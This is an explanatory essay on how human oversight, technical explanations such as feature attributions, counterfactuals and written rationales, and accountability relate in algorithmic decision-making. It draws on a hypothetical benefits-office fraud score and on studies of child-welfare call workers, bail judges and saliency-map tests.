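# Human oversight and technical explanation in accountability for AI systems

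## What do human oversight, explanation and accountability mean?

Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a treatment, a loan or a job interview. These systems usually come with two safeguards. Human oversight means that a person monitors the system and can step in. Technical explanation means information about why the system produced a particular output. People who recommend these safeguards often appeal to accountability, the idea that somebody should have to answer for the decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

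People use the terms "human oversight", "explanation" and "accountability" loosely in everyday speech, so two people can argue at length about whether oversight works before noticing that they mean different things by the word.

### A benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a city office that pays housing benefit uses a model to give each claim a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. The model bases the score on declared income, payroll records, address history and earlier changes of circumstance. Any claim that scores above 80 goes to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay it, ask for documents or stop the payment.

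One claim scores 91, and the claimant has declared less income than her payroll record shows. The caseworker phones her and learns that a former employer kept reporting wages for two months after she left. The model's inputs do not include this fact. The caseworker exercises contextual judgement when she takes it into account, meaning any use of facts, norms or circumstances that the system does not receive.

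*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

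Oversight must be deliberate, so a caseworker who receives a score is an overseer only if somebody has given her that role and trained her for it. Gaube and colleagues also expect oversight to be spread over several people. The caseworker can correct a single flag. An analyst who looks at thousands of flags can notice that one district produces twice as many as it used to, and have the model retrained. A compliance officer can check that the office meets its legal duties. One person may hold two roles, as the caseworker does when she uses the model to decide claims and also watches it for errors.

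That double role can give her conflicting duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and must also correct unfairness in the ranking. These duties conflict if the only remedy is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. A caseworker with a monthly target for closed cases faces a similar problem.

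### Kinds of explanation

A technical explanation is information about why a system produced an output, or why it behaves as it does in general. It may come straight from the model, or another process may generate it afterwards. The main kinds, for the claim that scored 91:

- An inherently transparent model, such as a short table of points, lets the caseworker read the rule itself and add up the score by hand.
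- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score, with the income mismatch, say, contributing the most.
- A counterfactual, or what-if analysis, gives a change in the inputs that would have kept the claim below 80.
- An example-based explanation shows past claims that resemble this one from the model's point of view.
- A written rationale is a passage of text, usually from a language model, that describes reasons for the score in ordinary sentences.

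An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. A plausible explanation may be unfaithful, and the caseworker cannot tell by reading it. Transparency is broader than explanation. It means that information about a system's data, purpose, design, performance and logs is available, though much of this information does not help explain why one claim scored 91.

### Accountability as a relation

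"Accountability" is the loosest of the three words. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complains that it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A forum can be a court, an auditor, an ombudsman, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a superior. If the office had stopped the woman's payment and she had appealed, the office would be the actor and the appeal tribunal would be the forum. The office would first have to tell the tribunal what it did and why. The tribunal could then question whether the information was adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally give a judgement, which might oblige the office to pay her back. For Bovens, accountability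 requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor merely provides information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, can often only expose a fault and leave enforcement to others.

Transparency alone is not accountability. The office could publish its model's error rates every month, and nobody in particular would have to read them, ask about them or act on them. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite, since forums need information, but says it does not amount to accountability. A letter explaining the claimant's score to her has the same weakness if she has nowhere to take it.

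"Explaining" a decision can also mean either justifying it or describing how the model produced its score. The tribunal wants the office to justify stopping a payment, while a technical explanation accounts for a score of 91. The office might have a perfect feature attribution and still no legal ground for its decision. A caseworker who has checked the payroll record herself can justify what she did without knowing how the model works. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) bases much of its position on this distinction. It argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that with a suitable division of work they can do so even when the system that supported them is opaque. That seems right, but it depends heavily on how the work is divided. If the caseworker simply forwards the score, there are no reasons for the decision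 beyond the reasons for the score.

### Following the model too much or too little

Caseworkers sometimes simply forward the score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The resulting error is overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which overreliance means accepting incorrect advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

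High accuracy alone does not meet that standard. If the model is right about 95 claims in 100 and the caseworker confirms every flag and every clearance, the office's results look good, but she has not distinguished correct outputs from wrong ones and would have confirmed the opposite output just as readily.

Experimenters often want something they can count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues in which a person decides alone, sees the system's advice, and then decides again. The cases of interest are those in which only the person or only the system is right at first.

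| First decision | System's advice | Person keeps the decision | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates follow from the table. Suppose the caseworker is initially right and the model is wrong in 40 claims, and she keeps her answer in 30 of them. In another 40, she is initially wrong and the model is right, and she changes her answer in 10. She resists bad advice three times in four, which is decent, but takes good advice only one time in four. Neither rate can be worked out from how often she agrees with the model overall.

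This scheme is narrower than the ordinary definition. A caseworker who starts out wrong and receives wrong advice that agrees with her has accepted incorrect advice, yet the table has no cell for her. And in the office as described she sees the score before she has formed any view at all, so the scheme does not apply unless the office changes its procedure. (There are reasons to change it. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a high risk score first tend to pick out the information that fits it, and one remedy they mention is to withhold the output until the person has made up her mind.)

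### What an overseer needs

Appropriate reliance describes a result, but not what must be in place for a caseworker to achieve it. Sterz and colleagues give the most careful answer to that question. They take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are all met.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing does not count, and neither does an override she is not allowed to use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar case. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or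 prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

*Epistemic access* means that the human overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions she has and what each would lead to. She does not need perfect knowledge, but sometimes she also needs to know the social or legal norms by which a result counts as harmful.

*Self-control* means that a human overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. She can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS calls this condition agency, and adds that operators have it only if they can override the system without fearing reprisals from their employer.

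*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. The EDPS uses Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, as an example of how an organisation can undermine these intentions. Staff had the formal task of reviewing automated debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

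Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in the definitions, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts of power and knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool. As a result, an office can always claim to have met the definitions.

Technical explanation supports only epistemic access. In their overview of factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues list "system understandability", their name for explainable AI and related design features, as a help to that condition alone. For example, feature attributions would not have given the Polish advisers permission to override, or removed the Robodebt staff's targets.

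Even within epistemic access, explanation supplies only part of what is needed. The same overview lists ten other factors that help, including training, domain expertise, good job design and independent thinking, and three that hurt: exhaustion, automation bias and time pressure. The overview is conceptual and does not measure how much each factor matters. In the benefits office, an attribution that traces the score of 91 to the income mismatch directs the caseworker to the payroll record. She cannot learn from the attribution that the record is wrong, what the law allows her to do about it, or what a month without payment would do to the claimant. Gaube and colleagues write that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but it does not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

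The overview also describes how accountability can help or hinder oversight. A caseworker who expects to justify her decisions may check each claim more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the model, she may learn not to override it, even when she knows it is wrong.

### Two meanings of "complementary"

In 2025 the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of 30 experts whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." *AI Explainability*, a repost of the magazine's article by Data Privacy Brasil, whose founding director sat on the panel, reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Most of them saw the two as complementary, with oversight keeping outputs accurate and within the organisation's values, and explainability showing why the system produced them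 and letting the people affected challenge them. Several panellists added that overseers who cannot see why a system produced its outputs end up approving them without real scrutiny.

The article does not identify the other 23% or explain their votes. It does include reservations, two of them from people it also quotes in favour of complementarity. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management calls explainability "a fallacy" because AI reasoning systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thinks many modern systems have grown too complex for a clear description of their behaviour. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore points to trade-offs between explainability and performance, and David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wants people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta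 Machine Intelligence Institute says explanation is sometimes impossible, and strong oversight and domain expertise then have to make up for its absence.

Most of these doubts concern whether explanations can be obtained, and they do not show that a good overseer needs them less. Buijsman discusses philosophers who challenge that need more directly. Durán and Jongsma argue that a sufficiently reliable system justifies trust in its results whether or not anyone can explain them. London adds that medicine has long used treatments whose workings nobody understood, and that preferring explainable but less accurate systems can harm patients. Buijsman replies that people using an accurate system do not automatically make accurate decisions.

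The panel's vote records the opinions of thirty invited people who reacted to a provocation. It is a clear statement of a common view, though it contains an ambiguity. It is not evidence that explanations improve oversight, or that explanations and oversight together improve decisions.

"Complementary" can mean that each safeguard supplies something the other lacks. The caseworker can ring the claimant, and an attribution can show her which input drove the score. This is a claim about what accountability requires, and it can be tested by asking whether a tribunal could get real answers from the office. Researchers also call a human-AI team complementary when it performs better than either the person or the system alone, which is a claim about results and can be tested by counting errors. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it as the most demanding of three levels of effective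 oversight, above taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that use a weaker test, checking only whether the joint outcome is better than the human's alone.

A team can pass either test without passing the other. Suppose the model alone would judge 85 claims in 100 correctly, the caseworker alone 75, and the two together 80. The team fails the second test because the office would make fewer errors without the caseworker. It may still pass the first, because someone can hear the woman with the wrong payroll record and someone can defend the decision. Now suppose the pair judges 90 correctly, but the office doesn't record its reasons or hear appeals. The team then passes the second test but fails the first, because nobody answers for its decisions.

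Real teams can do worse than the invented one. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86% accurate. Participants without the system scored 55.5%, and those with it scored 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, which is a clear case of underreliance. The EDPS accordingly includes the belief that combined systems work better among the flawed assumptions about oversight it lists, with the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a separate entry.

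## What can a human overseer see that the system cannot?

A caseworker who reviews a fraud score can improve on it only if she brings something the model didn't use. In the benefits office, she phoned the claimant and learned that a former employer had kept reporting wages after the job ended. A missing fact like this is the most familiar contribution a person can make. She may also notice, without any extra facts, that a claim doesn't fit the rule, or she may object that a factor shouldn't count against anyone, however well it predicts fraud.

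### The broken leg

The standard example of a missing fact comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with formulas. A formula with a good record predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg, so it is sensible to ignore the formula. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that the broken leg matters because people can establish it with high accuracy and it correlates strongly with staying at home.

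The payroll error meets both conditions, because the employer can confirm the leaving date and that date explains the income mismatch. A feeling that the claimant sounded evasive on the phone probably meets neither. Meehl meant his broken-leg example partly as a warning. He argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence that clear, and so can rarely if ever justify setting aside a valid statistical prediction.

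A better model alone does not solve this problem, because it cannot use a fact it never receives. If employers often report wages late, the office can add leaving dates to the model's inputs, which makes the caseworker's phone call less important. She can still find unusual facts that nobody thought to record.

### Cases the rule did not foresee

Suppose a claimant receives a lump sum that settles a dispute over wages she earned three years ago. The payroll record shows the payment, so no fact is missing, but the caseworker must still decide whether a rule against undeclared income should apply to it.

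*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains why software handles unusual cases badly. It builds on political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, the police officers, teachers and judges who turn written policy into decisions about people. An official who meets an unusual case can reconsider the rule's purpose before deciding. An algorithm applies the decision boundary it learned in training, and its developers can correct that boundary only after the decision, if anyone complains.

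One of Alkhatib and Bernstein's examples is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 against the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company changed the rule to allow them. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't feeding at the time, or if the child was much older. They debated the reasons for the rule before deciding what it covered. Facebook's later nudity detector removed several of these kinds of photo. On YouTube, videos with "transgender" in the title lost their advertising income, while the same videos without the word kept it. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would fix these errors, because language and customs keep changing and the rarest cases have few or no precedents.

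This argument rests on selected cases and describes the classifiers of 2019. It fits less well a language model that discusses a rule's purpose before classifying a claim. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) still list handling novel problems and knowing when they are likely to be wrong among the things people do better. But much of their evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025. They also say the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next, so it would be unwise to rest the whole case for oversight on that advantage.

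### Whether a factor ought to count

The office's model uses earlier changes of circumstance as an input. The office requires claimants to report every change, so the model raises the scores of people who obey the rules. A caseworker can object to this without claiming that the prediction is wrong, because people who report many changes may commit fraud more often.

Zacka (2018), a political theorist, spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States and found that front-line staff work from vague and conflicting directives. *When the State Meets the Street* argues that public policy depends on these workers' ability to act as moral agents who interpret the directives, balance competing values and ration scarce resources. No amount of data about past fraud can settle how much fairness to honest claimants should count against saving money.

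We cannot judge how well a caseworker does this by counting errors, because the dispute is partly about what counts as an error. It also matters who makes the judgement. If one caseworker quietly ignores earlier changes for claimants she finds sympathetic, two people with the same history get different treatment. The office would do better to decide openly whether to keep earlier changes as an input.

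### The record against expert judgement

When the aim is simply to predict an outcome, experts have a poor record against formulas. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl refers to 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, concludes that his early verdict in favour of statistics has stood up extremely well.

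Human judgment can be inconsistent in ways that a formula is not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study by Eren and Mocan of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges handed out longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A formula's output would not change with the result of a game. People also bring prejudices to the cases they decide, and an override can bring those prejudices back into a process that the formula might have made more even.

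Even an expert who predicts less accurately than a formula can know something the formula leaves out. Let X be the system's inputs, Y the outcome and H the human judgement. H adds information only if Y still depends on H among cases with the same X. For this, the person must have learned some fact U that is not in X and that affects Y.

Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm receives only X and makes the best possible use of it. The expert sees both X and U, but she notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her forecasts are a bit erratic. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than she is, yet her forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

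### A test for human expertise

In practice nobody has recorded U, so researchers cannot check directly whether the expert used it. Alur and colleagues devised a test that needs only the inputs, the human forecasts and the outcomes:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human forecasts as they stand.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are. Count the errors again.
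4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the shuffled forecasts do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert relies only on the inputs, it shouldn't matter which twin gets which forecast. If the real forecasts beat nearly all the shuffled versions, she is telling apart cases that no algorithm could distinguish using those inputs. The share from the last step is in effect the p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance.

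Suppose a caseworker reviews two claims with identical inputs. She pays the first and stops the second, and the first later proves honest and the second fraudulent. Swapping her decisions would raise the number of errors from zero to two. If she had paid both claims, or if both had been honest, the swap would not have changed the number of errors. So only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ provide evidence about whether she can see something the system cannot.

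Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard points system, rates a patient's risk using nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was back in hospital within 30 days of an initial discharge.

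By that measure the physicians were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. (The rule bought its accuracy at a price. It would have sent home 27% of the patients who had one of these bad outcomes, and the physicians sent home about 1%. A more cautious rule, which admitted everyone above 1, missed about 2% and was right 60% of the time.)

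The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. If the physicians had used only the nine inputs, the two numbers should have been about equal, but they differed significantly (p < 0.001). The physicians evidently knew something relevant that the score leaves out. The test can't identify what it was, but blood-thinning drugs are a plausible candidate because they make bleeding worse and the score doesn't include them.

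This is good evidence that the information exists, but only relative to those nine inputs. A model with access to medication records might capture some of it. The method also works less well when a system has hundreds of inputs, because close twins become hard to find, and it does not account for the possibility that admission itself changes a patient's outcome. Alur and colleagues regard a positive result as necessary for a person and an algorithm to do better together, but somebody still has to find a way to use what the person knows.

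### How many overrides are too many

Suppose the model decides 1,000 claims and gets 150 wrong. In 50 of the claims, the caseworker knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. The model is right in 30% of those 50, while she would be right in 90%. If she decides them herself, she replaces the model's 35 errors with 5 of her own, and the total falls from 150 to 120.

Encouraged by this, she decides another 200 claims herself, although she has no information about them that the model lacks. She gets 70% of them right, which means she makes 60 errors. The model makes 115 errors in the 950 claims outside the first 50, so it would have made about 24 in a typical 200.

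| Claims | Number | Errors if the model decides | Errors if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She holds a decisive fact | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| She takes over without one | 200 | about 24 | 60 |
| She leaves to the model | 750 | about 91 | not applicable |

The total is now about 156, slightly worse than if she had not intervened. About 168 extra claims are enough to cancel the gain from the first 50. To break even on the extra claims, she would need to match the model's accuracy of about 88%.

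She spoils the result by failing to tell the first 50 claims from the rest, but her knowledge in those 50 is still real. An office that looked only at her overall results might wrongly conclude that she knows nothing.

### Call workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether staff can tell when a risk score is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

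For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often returning zeros, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

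The workers paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have been mandatory about as often as those the tool had correctly marked as mandatory, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

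They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those wrongly marked.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the call and open the administrative records, where the correct data were still available, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Much of what they noticed was therefore information the tool should have had, and employers can provide information more easily than intuition. Making up for a tool's errors also takes time. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of a child-welfare agency, describes caseworkers doing extra repair work around algorithms that functioned badly, with inconsistent decisions as one result.

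The Allegheny study measures decisions mostly against the corrected score, so it shows that workers noticed faults in the tool, but not that they predicted harm to children better than a working version would have done on its own. The best outside check is the outcome of the investigations. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. However, opening a case is another official's judgement, not proof of harm.

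### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made the comparison that the Allegheny study lacks. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or facing a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. The law required them to consider only that risk, so accuracy is a fairer test here than in a benefits office, where staff must weigh other things.

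A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict equally well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

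Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better, a finding they kept in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody, which suggests that they often detained the wrong people.

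The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the information available to it in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they responded to things the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well, and more lenient toward defendants with aggravating factors that did predict it. The weaker judges' release rates also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rates showed no detectable change. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on causes suggestive, and their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones with confidence.

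These judges also had little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The Allegheny workers had the call itself and a database to search. The bail study is strong evidence against letting people overrule an algorithm after reading much the same file, but weaker evidence about overseers who can phone someone to find out more.

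Making judges answer for their decisions did not obviously help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright attributes to recommendations changing the consequences a judge may face for a decision. A judge's choice to override or follow a recommendation can therefore reflect fear of blame as much as knowledge of the case.

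Overseers may also lose the skill they need to notice what the system misses. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether call workers who start after the tool was introduced will check its scores as well as their predecessors did. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 field study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI assistance. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. But the study followed only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the drop may have little to do with lost skill.

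## What does a technical explanation tell you, and what does it leave out?

A caseworker looking at a high fraud score might want to know what rule the model follows, which inputs raised this score, or what would have kept it low. An explanation that answers one of these questions well may be useless for another.

| Kind of explanation | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
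| Inherently interpretable model | Training data and a limit on the model's form | A rule short enough to read | How does the model score anyone? |
| Feature attribution | The model, one case and something to compare it with | A number for each input | Which inputs moved this score away from the comparison? |
| Counterfactual | The model, one case and a list of permitted changes | An altered case with a different result | What would have changed the outcome? |
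| Written rationale | The case, and often the output, given to a language model | A few sentences | What reasons might support this output? |
| Mechanistic interpretability | A network's internal activity on many inputs | Internal features and their effects | What does the network compute on the way to its output? |

### A score that anyone can add up

Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud model with a much simpler one, which adds 2 points for each late filing and 3 for each change of address. A claimant with three late filings and two changes of address scores 12. The caseworker can check the sum on paper and see that nothing else affects the score.

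This model is inherently interpretable. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, but developers usually achieve it by restricting a model's form. For tables of data, they often keep the model short because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

The points table shows how the model scores every claimant, but the caseworker can't tell from it whether 12 is an unusual score or what sets this claimant apart from others.

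### Dividing a score among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, introduced a popular attribution method called SHAP. It adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. An analyst at the benefits office would apply it like this:

1. Start from the average score of all claimants.
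2. Reveal the claimant's inputs one at a time, and record how far each one moves the expected score.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes for each input.

The contributions add up to the gap between the claimant's score and the average. The order makes no difference if the inputs are independent of one another and the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Each contribution is then:

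contribution = weight × (claimant's value − average value)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof. Revealing an input replaces its average with the claimant's own value, which moves the expected score by exactly this amount. The calculation below assumes that the average claimant has 1 late filing and 0.5 changes of address.

| Input | Weight | Claimant | Average | Contribution |
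|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late filings | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 |
| Changes of address | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 |

The claimant scores 12 points, 6 for late filings and 6 for address changes. The average claimant scores 3.5, with 2 for late filings and 1.5 for address changes. Each factor's contribution is its difference from the average, so address changes contribute 4.5 points and late filings contribute 4, even though the claimant has 6 points for each.

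A different comparison can reverse the ranking. If the comparison is a claimant with no late filings and one change of address, late filings contribute 6 and moving contributes 3. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that each kind of answer is valid for its own comparison, and that nobody can interpret an attribution without knowing which comparison the analyst chose.

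Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Suppose the office also records whether people rent privately. The model doesn't use this information, but private renters average one change of address, compared with half a change across all claimants. In one version of the Shapley calculation, the analyst fills in the unrevealed inputs without regard to the revealed ones, and renting gets a contribution of 0. In another version, the analyst fills them in with values typical of claimants who share the revealed inputs. If this claimant rents privately, revealing that first raises the expected score by 1.5 points. Averaged over the possible orders of revealing the inputs, renting contributes 0.75 points and the contribution of address changes drops to 3.75.

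A claimant who received the second version might complain that the model penalises renters, even though it contains no such rule. But one who received the first would not learn that renters tend to score higher. Sarpong and Commey say that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless its version is stated.

### What would have changed the result

A contribution does not forecast what would happen if the input changed, though people easily read it that way. Lundberg and Lee use an invented sickness score that shows the difference. A patient scores 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, the average of adding 5 when it is counted first and subtracting 3 when it is counted second. Yet curing only the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

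A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. If the benefits office reviews every claim that scores above 10, one fewer late filing would have brought the claimant's score down to 10, and one fewer change of address would have brought it down to 9, so either would have spared her the review. Somebody has to decide which to show her, and the choice matters because she can file on time in future but cannot undo a move.

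### A correct explanation of a bad decision

The contributions of 4 and 4.5 are exact, but the caseworker could still treat the claimant unjustly by acting on them. She may have moved twice to escape a violent partner. The model received only the number of moves, not the reason for them, so her 4.5 would be the same as that of someone who moved twice to avoid investigators. The caseworker has to ask her why she moved, or find the reason in a record that the model does not use.

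Or suppose a clerk stamped one filing as late when it had arrived on time. With the correct count, late filings would contribute 2 instead of 4 and the score would be 10, so the office would not have reviewed the claim. The attribution of 4 is still faithful, because the model did use the wrong count. To find the error, someone must compare the record with the original form.

People also can't tell from the 4.5 whether moving house should count, even if it does predict fraud. The attribution does help here, because the claimant and her lawyer can see that address changes raised the score and can object to that.

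Explanations are worse at drawing attention to a missing input. Courts in the United States use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. According to Rudin, it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission in a transparent model, but not in an attribution that lists only the five largest contributions.

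### Faithful or merely plausible

The points table is a faithful explanation because it is the model itself. A written rationale isn't guaranteed to be faithful, and may only be plausible. A language model asked to justify the score of 12 might write that frequent moves suggest an attempt to avoid contact. The caseworker may find this convincing, even though the points model contains nothing about avoiding contact.

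*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes systems that give their reasons after the answer, before it, or together with it. Even when the reasons come first, they may not be faithful, because the model may still reach its answer in some other way.

Researchers usually cannot observe the true reasons for an output, so they test faithfulness indirectly:

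- They delete the inputs that the explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They also keep only those inputs and check whether the prediction survives. But a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone.
- They can remove the marked inputs from all the data and train a new model. If the explanation picked out the right inputs, accuracy should fall further than after a random removal. This avoids the strange sentences, at the price of repeated training.
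- They insert a word into a text. If the answer changes, a faithful rationale should mention the new word. Sun reports the objection that this only checks whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and not whether the same internal process produced the answer and the rationale.
- They train a model to rely on a shortcut that they planted, such as a particular word, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Here they do know the right answer, but only for the shortcut they planted.

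The results of these tests often conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. Sun found that training a language model to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning did not consistently improve its results on the others. A supplier who advertises "faithful explanations" should therefore have to say which test the claim is based on.

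### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

For images, attribution is often shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays much the same cannot be explaining what it learned. The paper also compared maps from a network trained on the original labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

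*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test because their maps depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Simple gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed. A clear outline of a dog can persuade people that a network recognises dogs, even if the method would have drawn the same outline for a network with random weights.

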